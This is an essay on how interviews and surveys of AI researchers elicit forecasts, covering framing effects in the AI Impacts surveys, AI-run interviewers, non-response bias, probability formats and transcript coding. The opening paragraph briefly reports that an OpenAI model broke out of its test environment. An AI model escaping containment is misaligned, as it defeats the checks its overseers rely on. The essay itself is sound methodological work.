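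Field also wrote almost a year after the interviews. By then more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed the statement about automated research, and an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment. Field mentions both events, and they may have affected his opinion as much as the interviews did. Interviewers could make their change of mind more informative by writing down what they expect before the first interview and updating the notes every few interviews. Readers could then see whether the questions became friendlier to one side as the notes changed.

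### Does it help to know the science?

Robinson's complaint that Gilbert and Mulkay had not understood the science raises the question of how much an interviewer needs to know. In the mid-1990s the sociologist Harry Collins began a long period of close contact with gravitational-wave physicists. After some years he found he could join in their technical discussions, although he was not a physicist, and he called this ability interactional expertise. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, describe it as fluency in the language of a specialism, which a person can gain by talking to specialists without doing their work. Their first published definition, in 2002, was less demanding and required only enough expertise "to interact interestingly with participants and carry out a sociological analysis".

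An argument from 2000 shows what this fluency can add to an interview. Barry Barish directed LIGO, which was building gravitational-wave detectors with four-kilometre arms. Some researchers thought the team should first study sources of noise in a 40-metre prototype. Barish told Collins that the prototype had already reduced noise to about the level the big detectors needed, and that their longer arms would provide the remaining sensitivity. An interviewer who knew little physics would probably have written down that only engineering remained.

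Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique for getting more light into the detector. Barish said it had not. When Collins asked why the big detectors needed it, Barish explained that longer arms take more light to fill. Collins then asked whether some noise could depend on how the team set up the detector. "Of course," said Barish, though he called such noise technical rather than fundamental, meaning that it would take hard work but posed no basic obstacle. Collins's three questions had narrowed the claim that the prototype had settled the matter to one about a single kind of noise.

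Collins asked better questions but was still wrong. LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015, and Barish shared a Nobel Prize for it two years later. The exchange did improve the record of Barish's reasoning, and many interviews with AI researchers need similar follow-ups. When a researcher says a method will keep working on a larger model, an informed interviewer can ask what changes at the larger scale and whether anyone has tested the method there.

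Interviewers who learn a field's language from particular people also pick up those people's opinions. Collins took his case against Barish from Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist. An interviewer who learns about AI from safety researchers will know their objections to an optimistic forecast, but may not know the best objections to a pessimistic one. An interviewer and interviewee with the same background can also leave a shared assumption unexamined. If both think that higher scores on coding tests bring AI closer to doing research, the interviewee will not explain why and the interviewer will not ask, though an outsider might.

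Few interviewers could match Collins, who once answered questions well enough to pass as a gravitational-wave physicist. He had spent nearly a decade in close contact with the field by then, and the test banned mathematical questions and avoided personal ones. Collins and Evans don't require interviewers to pass such a test, but suggest that researchers ask themselves what kinds of question they could not answer, and whether those gaps undermine their claims about the group. They also note that a clear explanation can make people feel they understand a science when they don't. This could easily happen to an interviewer whose subject explains things well.

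On balance, it is worse for an interviewer to know too little than too much, because an expert can still ask naive questions, while a novice won't know to ask about power recycling. To guard against shared assumptions, a team could show its first few transcripts to a specialist who disagrees with the team and ask which follow-up questions the interviewers missed.

### Would an AI interviewer be more neutral?

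An AI interviewer can ask thousands of people the same questions without getting tired, and one interviewee's arguments need not affect how it treats the next. Anthropic (2025) built one from its own model, Claude, and tested it on 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 from creative professions and 125 from science, including physicists, chemists and data scientists.

The tool, Anthropic Interviewer, drafts questions from a research goal, and human researchers edit the interview plan. It then holds a text conversation of 10 to 15 minutes with each person and adapts its questions to the answers. Finally, a human researcher analyses the transcripts with the tool, while another AI program groups the answers by theme. Among the scientists interviewed, 91% wanted more help from AI in their research, but trust and reliability were the main obstacle in 79% of their interviews.

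The interviewer was not neutral, because Anthropic sells AI and used its own AI to ask people what they thought of AI. The interviewer's instructions included the researchers' hypotheses about each group, which could have steered its follow-up questions. Anthropic acknowledges that people may have answered differently because they knew an AI was interviewing them. In the interviews, 65% of participants described AI's role in their work mainly as assisting them rather than doing tasks for them. In a separate analysis of conversations with Claude, 47% of tasks looked like assistance. The two groups were different people who may have used different products, so the gap does not prove that anyone adjusted their answers for the interviewer.

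Some participants criticized AI bluntly. An economist told the tool that the problem with AI was that it could not be trusted not to lie, and a chemical engineer complained that AI panders to its users. Nearly 98% rated their satisfaction with the conversation at least 5 out of 7, but people can enjoy an interview that leads them to give misleading answers.

In the most informative experiment, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (*Can AI interview?*, 2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to an AI or human interviewer for a text chat about seeking help with their studies. The students knew which kind of interviewer they had.

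| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 21 |
| Average number of questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Average length of an answer, in characters | 112 | 150 |
| Average text from each student, in characters | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| How specific the answers were, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 | 0 |

The AI interviewer collected more text mainly because it needed about 3 seconds to produce a question, while the humans needed 39. The difference in specificity could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a human advantage of up to about 0.7 points. People may have skipped the AI's questions because they took it less seriously, got tired of its follow-ups, or found it less awkward to refuse a machine. Less awkward refusals would be useful with sensitive subjects, because evasive answers can be harder to notice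 than skipped questions.

The comparison favored the AI in some ways, because the two human interviewers had some training but were not experts, and they had to type, so they could not use their voice or manner. But the AI was also at a disadvantage, because it was a small model that ran on the researchers' own computers and was far weaker than today's leading models. The team threw out its four interviews from the first day, when it malfunctioned. Guven and colleagues say that their results do not show that AI can replace expert interviewers.

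Other studies add less evidence than their number suggests. The pilot study in *AInterviewer* (2026) used the same model and measures and got nearly identical statistics, so it is almost certainly the same experiment. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2024), students in a class took part in both kinds of interview in random order, but the human interviewers were fellow students who had just heard a 10-minute talk on interviewing. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) is larger, with 450 participants and five AI interviewers covering topics such as weight management and AI at work, but it tested whether simulated interviews predict the results of real ones, not whether AI does better than a person. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) warns of shallow follow-up questions and misunderstood answers, which would do the most damage in a technical conversation.

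None of these studies chose interviewees for their influence, rank or rare knowledge. The closest is *MimiTalk* (2025), which compared human and AI interviewers using the same outline. Its analysts did not know which type of interviewer had produced each transcript. The interviewees had backgrounds in fields including microbiology, computer science and economics, but that alone does not make them elite. The scientists in Anthropic's test came through websites that offer small paid tasks, where few leading researchers are likely to look for work.

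An AI interviewer might suit leading researchers because a strong model contains enough knowledge of most sciences to produce the kind of question Collins asked. It could also give half the interviewees one definition of an intelligence explosion and half another, at almost no extra cost. But an OpenAI employee would be unwise to discuss unreleased work with a tool that runs on Anthropic's computers. A model on a university's own machines, like the one Guven and colleagues used, would avoid that problem. Senior people may also refuse to spend an hour talking to a machine. This could be tested by randomly offering lab researchers a human or an AI interviewer and counting how many in each group accept.

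## What do surveys of AI experts show about the effect of wording?

Surveys with thousands of respondents can measure how much the wording of a question changes the answers, which Field and colleagues did not test in their interviews. The organisers write two versions of a question and randomly assign one to each respondent. The two groups are alike on average in age, employer, temperament and opinions, so a large difference between their answers must come from the wording. This difference is called a framing effect if both versions ask about the same thing.

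Interviewers who ask AI researchers about the future are doing expert elicitation, which means asking specialists for judgments, usually probabilities or dates, about things nobody can measure yet. Surveys show how much these judgments can change when only the wording of the question changes. A single interview can't reveal this framing effect, because answering one version of a question can affect how someone answers another.

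### Seventeen years or thirty-four

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research organisation, has led four large surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results were still to come when Grace wrote about the surveys' methods in 2025. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, who had all recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published its results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which appeared in a journal in October 2025, two years after respondents had answered. AI has advanced so much since they answered that the dates below are useless as a current forecast, but the experiments on wording are still informative.

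One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which the team defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The team told respondents to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. It asked a randomly chosen half of them how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

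Someone with a settled opinion should give the same forecast whether asked for dates or probabilities. A person who thinks there is an even chance within 20 years can answer "20 years" when asked about 50%, or "50%" when asked about 20 years. The team fitted a smooth curve through each person's three answers and averaged the curves in each group. The average chance reached 50% after 17 years among people who gave dates for fixed probabilities, and after 34 years among those who gave probabilities for fixed years.

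Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022, with the fixed-years version always producing later dates, but they don't explain it. People who are unsure may be influenced by the numbers in the question, so that a list ending in 50 years makes a distant date seem reasonable. The curve-fitting may also contribute, since in the fixed-years version the analysts must often estimate the 50% date from answers that are far from 50%.

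The 17-year gap is larger than the change in researchers' opinions during the year ChatGPT appeared. With the two versions combined, the date for a 50% chance moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. That change is still believable, because the team combined the same two versions in both years. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. Researchers did come to expect the technology sooner, but how soon depends heavily on the wording of the question.

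### Every task or every job

Asking about occupations instead of tasks made a far bigger difference. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks, and 774 answered one about the "full automation of labor", the point when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined date for a 50% chance was 2047 for all tasks, 24 years after the survey, and 2116 for all occupations, 93 years after it.

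The two dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, or can itself count as one large task, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap of about 70 years, so framing may not explain all of it. Respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the team does.

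The two questions also differed in other ways. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people asked about occupations could allow for delays from a war or a collapse. The occupations group also gave separate dates for truck drivers, shop assistants, surgeons and AI researchers, then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated, before giving a date for all occupations. Thinking about such a job probably led them to give a later date. Both differences push the date for occupations later, but nobody can say by how much, because everyone in that group got the same questions and instructions. A future survey could measure each effect by changing one thing at a time, for instance by asking half of the occupations group about all occupations without the earlier questions.

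As a third approach, the team asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, and projected that rate forwards. The median projection was 19 years, which is close to the answer for tasks but far from the answer for occupations.

### Four questions about catastrophe

Wording had less influence on estimates of how likely AI is to end in disaster. All respondents were asked to suppose that high-level machine intelligence will exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each also received one of three questions, chosen at random, about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

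| What respondents gave a probability for | Median | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 10% | 51% |

In the last row, people rated extinction from losing control of AI slightly higher than extinction from AI in general, though it can't be more likely, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The difference of four percentage points between the two shares could be due to chance. If it is real, the likely reason is that naming a cause makes an outcome easier to imagine. An interviewer who describes a particular disaster before asking how likely disaster is may get higher estimates for the same reason.

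Some changes of wording made no difference. The team asked how much society should prioritise research on AI safety, and gave half of the respondents an extra example of such research, about biased AI systems. Both halves gave the same answers.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the median of 5% in three of the four versions. First, people favor round numbers, and so many answered exactly 5% that the median can stay the same when opinions change. Between 2022 and 2023, the average probability given to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, but the median was 5% in both years. Second, all four versions asked for a percentage, so comparing them can't show whether answering in another form would change the results.

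Other teams' surveys suggest that the form of the answer matters. Grace and colleagues mention a 2022 survey that asked researchers in computational linguistics to agree or disagree that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. 36% agreed. In the 2023 survey, 58% put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome. The comparison is loose, because the two surveys covered different researchers and only about 5% of the linguistics group took part. But the same person could easily write "5%" on one form and tick "disagree" on the other, because a one-in-twenty chance may not strike them as plausible. In a 2019 survey of researchers who had published at two of the conferences covered by the 2023 survey, who chose among much the same outcomes, the median for "extremely bad" was 2%.

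### Did worried researchers answer more often?

About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. Randomly assigning question wordings doesn't correct for the missing 85%. If the people who answered are unusual, the two groups given different wordings are unusual in the same way.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, who read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them were written from the point of view of an "AI-doomer", and objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist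 at Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she doesn't do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people and those keen to be heard, and noted that its list of conferences left out the main ones on AI ethics.

The critics also noted that AI Impacts has had funding from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and considers AI one of its main worries. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that opinions at AI Impacts vary more than people think.

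Grace defended the survey in full in the 2025 FAQ for AI Impacts. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most recipients could not have known they would be asked about extinction. The team also offered payment, typically $50, and sent many reminders. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so hardly anyone left in protest.

That 95% excludes people who opened the survey and left without answering anything. According to Grace, they were about 15% of those who looked at the questions, or roughly 490 people. If all of them, like Dietterich, would have put the risk below 5%, adding them would reduce the share who gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from 58% to 49%. Even this extreme assumption would only just pull the median below 5%.

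The views of the about 16,700 researchers who never looked at the survey are a larger unknown. If researchers who see a risk of 5% or more were 1.4 times as likely to respond as those who don't, the true share would be 50% instead of 58%, and at any higher ratio the median would drop below 5%. Response rates do sometimes differ that much between groups. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate, and on average they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. But women were only about a tenth of those invited. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their absence had the opposite effect. Even if people who see a risk of 5% or more were three times as likely to respond, they would still make up nearly a third of all those invited. The exact median is therefore less secure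 than the finding that such concern is common in the field.

Grace's best argument is based on respondents who had barely considered the subject. The team asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Only about 10% chose the highest option, a particular interest, and this group probably includes nearly all the AI safety specialists. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, the same as in the whole sample. People who had thought so little about the danger are unlikely to have answered the survey because they feared it.

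This argument works well against the charge that alarmed people were overrepresented in the survey, but it raises a different problem. People who have never thought about extinction by AI must come up with a probability on the spot, and they are the most likely to be influenced by the question. When they give the same 5% as everybody else, the opinion may be widespread, or 5% may be what people tend to write when asked for the percentage chance of something they consider unlikely.

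A bigger sample would not resolve the dispute over who answers. In 2025, O'Donovan and colleagues published a survey of AI researchers with about 4,250 respondents, 53% more than the 2023 survey, but a response rate of only 4%. The extra 1,500 people reduce the margin of error due to chance from about 1.9 percentage points to 1.5, but the share of invited researchers whose opinions are missing rises from 85% to 96%. According to Grace, O'Donovan and colleagues also chose whom to invite in a way that outsiders can't check, report no attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias, and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. Grace is hardly neutral, since she was comparing their survey with her own.

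### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute found the largest effect. In one of its surveys, the median estimate of the chance that humanity will be extinct by 2100 was 5%. When the institute asked again in a different format, the median fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million.

The change from 5% to 1 in 15 million came from a survey of 912 college graduates, not AI experts, although people sometimes cite it against surveys of AI experts. The institute recruited the graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. It published the result in its 2023 report on a tournament about threats to humanity, but the survey was separate from the tournament. The tournament brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg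 and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two groups argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and hardly changed each other's minds.

In the first round, these members of the public gave percentages. Their median estimate was 5% for extinction from any cause, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then went back to people from the same sample and showed them about ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands on tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn will become president of the United States. It asked them to answer by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

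The institute had changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so the result can't show which mattered. It also had the same people answer in both formats, one after the other, instead of randomly assigning each person to one. Some may have taken the second request as a sign that their first answer was too high. These problems make the cause uncertain, though they couldn't plausibly account for the whole 750,000-fold change.

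Ezra Karger, a research director at the institute, described a follow-up in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When the institute removed the least likely events from the list of examples, several people chose the lowest remaining number. They seem to have meant "as unlikely as anything you can name". If so, both 5% and 1 in 15 million express a vague idea on whatever scale was available, rather than measure what they believed.

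The institute's staff make a good case that this is a problem with eliciting small probabilities, not proof that wording can push any answer anywhere. Everyday life gives people practice with chances like 30% or 80%, but almost none in telling 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 1,000,000. A scale from 0 to 100 also leaves little room to distinguish chances below 1%, while a "1 in X" format makes them easier to separate. These problems don't arise when the question is whether AI will be able to write a good novel by 2030, because most people's answers lie well inside the scale. The doubling from 17 to 34 years is therefore a better guide to how wording affects ordinary forecasts.

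Grace doubts that the result applies to the AI researchers. Someone who thought the chance was 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave figures well above 5%, such as 10% or 50%, which are unlikely to be clumsy ways of writing tiny fractions. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give numbers that are similar to other researchers' or slightly higher, whereas more thought should lower the number if 5% were a slip.

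The first of these arguments is weaker than it looks, because the public also answered 5% and then 1 in 15 million. The last is stronger. An employee of the institute, in a personal comment, also expected the effect to be smaller among experts, because they mostly had opinions already, and among superforecasters, because they are used to probabilities. But even an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would turn 5% into less than 0.01%. When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters, so the size of the effect among experts was unknown.

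Examples can also push estimates up. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct answer of about 1 in 50,000. This is only one person answering one question, but it shows how researchers can compare formats. They can test each one on rare events with known frequencies, then use the most accurate format for events nobody can check. Early results from a study of this kind suggested that some formats produce more accurate forecasts than others, though the study had only a few hundred participants at the time.

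### When the report changes the question

The wording of a survey's results can also mislead. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public new questions every month. One question in the first round described slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. That November the institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

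Critics soon raised two objections to the fixed set of scenarios. First, even the "slow" scenario included AI that could handle about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs and household robots that could load a dishwasher, so someone who expected much less had no option to choose. Second, calling this scenario slow might suggest to respondents that it was the least they could sensibly expect. The institute answered that respondents only had to say which scenario fitted best, and that more scenarios would have tired them out. It also reported that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. This reply doesn't remove the worry, because people who disagree so much about what a scenario describes may choose the same one for opposite reasons.

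The second objection was more damaging. The institute had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, not how probable rapid progress was. A forecast of that vote can differ a good deal from a probability.

Suppose an expert sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 10% to choose it by mistake if it isn't. Her average forecast of the vote is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. If she pictures only the most likely future, in which progress is not rapid, she will write 10%. If she misreads the question as asking for the probability of rapid progress, she will write 20%. The same belief can therefore produce three different answers. The institute's scoring rule rewarded the average forecast, but few people do that calculation in the middle of a long survey, and at least one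 respondent later said he had misread the question.

The institute asked experts to forecast a panel's vote so that it could score the forecasts and reward accurate ones. In 2030 people may still disagree about how fast progress has been, but anyone will be able to count the votes. The institute accepted the criticism of how it had reported the answers, and the corrected version states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. But the institute still could not tell how each respondent had understood the question. One critic suggested that future surveys ask for both the person's own probability, to show what people believe, and a forecast of the panel's vote, to allow scoring.

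This concerned one of 18 questions, and the institute argued that several pieces of evidence supported each of its main findings. The same kind of slip could happen in any interview study in which researchers shorten a question when they write up the answers.

The panel's eighth round, in April and May 2026, shows how much a summary can leave out even when the question is clear. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports in a heading that most experts expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100, "with a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". This time respondents did give a probability, but it was the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert put this at 80%, and 2050 is the median date assuming it happens at all. Taking both answers together, the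 chance of agreement by 2050 is closer to 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are rough because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly. The announcement also defines AGI in two ways. In the main text, a system must outperform all but the best tenth of professionals, while in a footnote it must outperform the very best.

The same round included a more reliable comparison. The institute repeated a question from mid-2025 about how important AI will have been by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered the same question, neither the wording nor a change in participants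 can explain the rise. It shows that these forecasters had come to expect more from AI, even if people disagree about what a score of 8.06 means.

### Two kinds of repeatable result

Replicating a study means repeating it, with either the same questions or different ones, to see whether the finding recurs. A finding can recur in one kind of replication and not the other.

| Result | Same question asked again | Question or format changed |
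|---|---|---|
| AI researchers' date for a 50% chance that machines beat people at every task | 2061, 2060 and 2047 in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys | Half as far away with fixed probabilities as with fixed years, and 2116 for occupations |
| Later dates for occupations than for tasks | More than 60 years later in all three surveys | Unknown, because several differences between the questions always came together |
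| AI researchers' median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% in all three surveys | 5% or 10% in three related questions, all of which used percentages |
| The public's median chance of extinction by 2100 | Not part of the experiment | From 5% to 1 in 15 million |

The first row shows why asking the same question again is not enough. In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts got almost the same date, about 2060, for machines that outperform people at every task. The same respondents could have given a date decades earlier or later if the team had used only one of the two formats, or had asked about jobs. The agreement between the surveys shows that the procedure was consistent, but not that the respondents already had a firm date in mind.

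Repeating a question exactly is still the best way to detect change. If Grace and colleagues had improved the wording between 2022 and 2023, nobody could have told whether the 13-year shift came from researchers or from the new wording. Asking different questions is better for learning what people believe at a given time, which is usually the aim of interviews. AI researchers express concern about catastrophe reasonably consistently across four versions of the question, although their level of concern remains uncertain until someone tries a format other than percentages. Their expected date for high-level machine intelligence, however, depends on how the question is asked.

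### What carries over to interviews

Two of the interview studies used different definitions. Gates asked about all human jobs, and the interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked about cognitive tasks. In the 2023 survey, forecasts for a similar pair of definitions, one about tasks and one about occupations, were 70 years apart. If Gates's interviewees gave later dates than the safety specialists, a reader might conclude that the specialists expect faster progress, but much of the difference could come from the word "jobs". Dates from interview studies with different definitions shouldn't be averaged or charted together.

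Comparisons within one study are safer if everyone hears the same words, but in a semi-structured interview they often don't. Survey experiments vary the wording at random, whereas an interviewer may vary it based on their impression of the person, for example by asking a lab employee for a date and a professor for a probability. A difference between two groups may then reflect their opinions or the interviewer's wording, and researchers can't tell which from the transcripts. Interviewers can avoid this by reading word for word the few questions whose answers they plan to compare and keeping the rest of the conversation loose.

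Small probabilities need particular care. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Karger recalled a podcast in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. As Karger paraphrased it, Khan said she had to be an optimist, and then put the chance at about 15%. Many safety researchers would call that figure alarming, so whether Khan came across as an optimist or a pessimist would depend on whether a write-up quoted only her word or only her number. When an interviewee says that a risk is low, or gives a figure of a few per cent, the interviewer can ask them to name something about as likely, such as a house fire this year or a coin landing on heads ten times in a row. If the comparison doesn't fit the number, the interviewee can choose which to keep.

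Interviewers can also ask a person about the contradiction, which none of these surveys did. They could ask early in the interview for the year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task, and half an hour later for the chance that machines can do every job by that same year. Some people will remember their first answer and make the second one match, so this method will understate the effect of wording. But those who give conflicting answers can say whether they misunderstood, had no firm opinion, or see a real difference between a job and the tasks that make it up. AI Impacts has thousands of answers to both questions and still can't tell which of these explains the gap. Twenty careful interviews might not settle it either, but they would show which explanations researchers find convincing.

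## How do transcripts become findings, and can anyone else check them?

At ordinary speaking speed, 25 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes come to roughly 190,000 words. Researchers reduce the transcripts to a few findings by coding, which means labelling passages so that they can group and count views. Readers usually see only the totals and a handful of quotations. Coding takes judgement at every step, and a different but equally reasonable judgement can change a published number.

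### One remark, from recording to essay

Field and colleagues recorded their interviews on Google Meet and transcribed them with speech-recognition software. Field, who had conducted the interviews, then read the transcripts and labelled ideas that came up in several of them. This is inductive coding, in which the labels come from the transcripts rather than a list drawn up beforehand. Field grouped related labels into broader themes.

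In one of the remarks, a doctoral student predicted what AI companies would do with a model that could speed up AI research. The student thought a company would not release such a model, partly because competitors could distil it (train a cheaper model to imitate it). Instead, the student expected the company to make its own distilled versions and run those for customers.

The paper quotes this remark twice. It uses the longer version, which includes the cheaper models, to illustrate the point that companies need not choose between secrecy and release. It uses the shorter version, which stops before the cheaper models, to illustrate a code for worries about security and the spread of AI capabilities. Field found this code in six transcripts. One version also has "not economical" where the other has "uneconomical". Neither version misrepresents the student, but a reader who saw only the shorter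 one would probably conclude that the student expected secrecy, while the longer one describes a compromise.

Another small change affects the meaning more. A former lab employee explained why people in labs and universities see AI so differently. In the paper, the speaker calls first-hand experience of rapid progress "the large part". In Field's August 2026 essay, the same sentence has "the largest difference", which ranks experience above the essay's other two explanations, hiring and hype. The speaker may well have meant that, but only the recording could confirm the wording.

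### Seventeen of 25, or ten of 20

According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be "increasingly reserved for internal use" at companies or governments. A figure on the same subject covers only the 20 participants who took a clear position. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six had "nuanced" views. A reader could therefore report the share who expected internal use as 68% or 50%.

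Both counts may be right, because they seem to measure different things. Someone who thinks companies will sell a weaker model and keep the best one agrees with the sentence in the abstract, but belongs under "nuanced" in the figure. The abstract also mentions governments. The two counts may also come from different coders, since Field developed the codes for the themes himself but had Anthropic's Claude assign people to the categories in the figures.

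Adding the nuanced group to the ten gives 16, so at least one of the 17 must be among the four who expected public release or the five whom the figure leaves out. That is possible too, since a person can expect internal use to grow and still think companies will eventually release their models. Field and colleagues could clear this up by listing the 17 participant numbers. Until then, 17 of 25 is a fair count of people who expected more secrecy of some kind, but too high for people who expected companies simply to keep these models to themselves.

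The abstract and the results also seem to disagree about what worried participants most. In the abstract, the most frequent concerns are concentration of power and progress that accelerates behind closed doors. In the results, concentration of power comes up in only six transcripts, while 18 contain the worry that automated research would amplify other risks and 17 the worry that society could not adapt in time. The abstract may be based on the number of remarks rather than the number of people, in which case a few participants who kept returning to power would raise the total. Or it may rely on a broader definition of power concentration, one that includes the argument, found in 12 transcripts, that companies would hold models back to protect a competitive advantage. A published codebook, which lists each code with its definition and examples, would help readers find out.

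Studies also differ in whether they can count one person in more than one category. In the figures by Field and colleagues, each participant has a single position. On *Interviews*, the website for Gates's project, the percentages for when human-level AI might arrive add up to 118%, because several researchers gave more than one answer. Comparing percentages from the two studies would be a mistake even if the questions were identical.

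### From "almost all" to "universally"

Field and colleagues are cautious about claiming a consensus, but they vary in how strongly they describe agreement. They write in the abstract that the researchers they interviewed agree that recursive improvement is possible, while in the results they mention one exception in one place and two in another.

The wording about policy became stronger over time. According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured measures based on transparency. The results give no count for this, only that five people clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits. The two statements are compatible, because someone can favour transparency without preferring it to fixed limits. In the essay, however, Field writes that the interviewees "universally agreed on two priorities": that the government and the public should know more about AI developments, and that the government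 should be better able to forecast AI and build safeguards.

None of the 14 main questions was about the government's ability to forecast AI, and the paper gives no count of the people who raised it. Perhaps all 25 did so when they discussed how to reduce the risks. Unlike his readers, Field has read the transcripts. But a single dissenter would make "universally" false, so justifying the word requires checking every transcript and, as with the biochemists and Mitchell's theory, stating exactly what everybody accepted.

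### Would a second reader have agreed?

Inter-rater reliability is how far two people who code the same transcripts independently agree, beyond what chance would produce. Field and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calculate it, because Field developed the codes alone. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of transcripts on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept their own proportion of yeses. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

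Suppose two coders read 25 transcripts and decide whether each speaker considers automated AI research a severe risk. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 18 | 2 |
| First coder: no | 2 | 3 |

The two coders agree on 21 of the 25 transcripts, or 84%. Each says yes to 20, or 80%, so by chance they would both say yes 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both say no 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.50. By a common convention, agreement counts as substantial only when kappa is above about 0.6.

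Both coders would publish the same headline figure, 20 of 25, although they disagree about four people. Those four could reverse a comparison between groups. If the sample included seven lab employees and nine academics, as Field's did, the two people only the first coder counts as worried might be lab employees, and the two only the second counts might be academics. The first coder could then find that all seven lab employees and five of the nine academics are worried, and report that lab employees are more worried. The second would find five of the seven lab employees and seven of the nine academics, and report that academics are slightly more worried.

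Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the answers fall in one category. If the coders had both said yes to 10 transcripts and no to 11, with the same four disagreements, they would still agree on 84%, but kappa would be 0.68. For *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), two people coded conversations with an AI system, and ten of their twelve labels reached a kappa of at least 0.65. The other two were the rarest, so the study also reports a version of kappa that corrects for rarity. With two categories, that version is twice the proportion of agreement, minus one, which is 0.68 in both of the invented examples.

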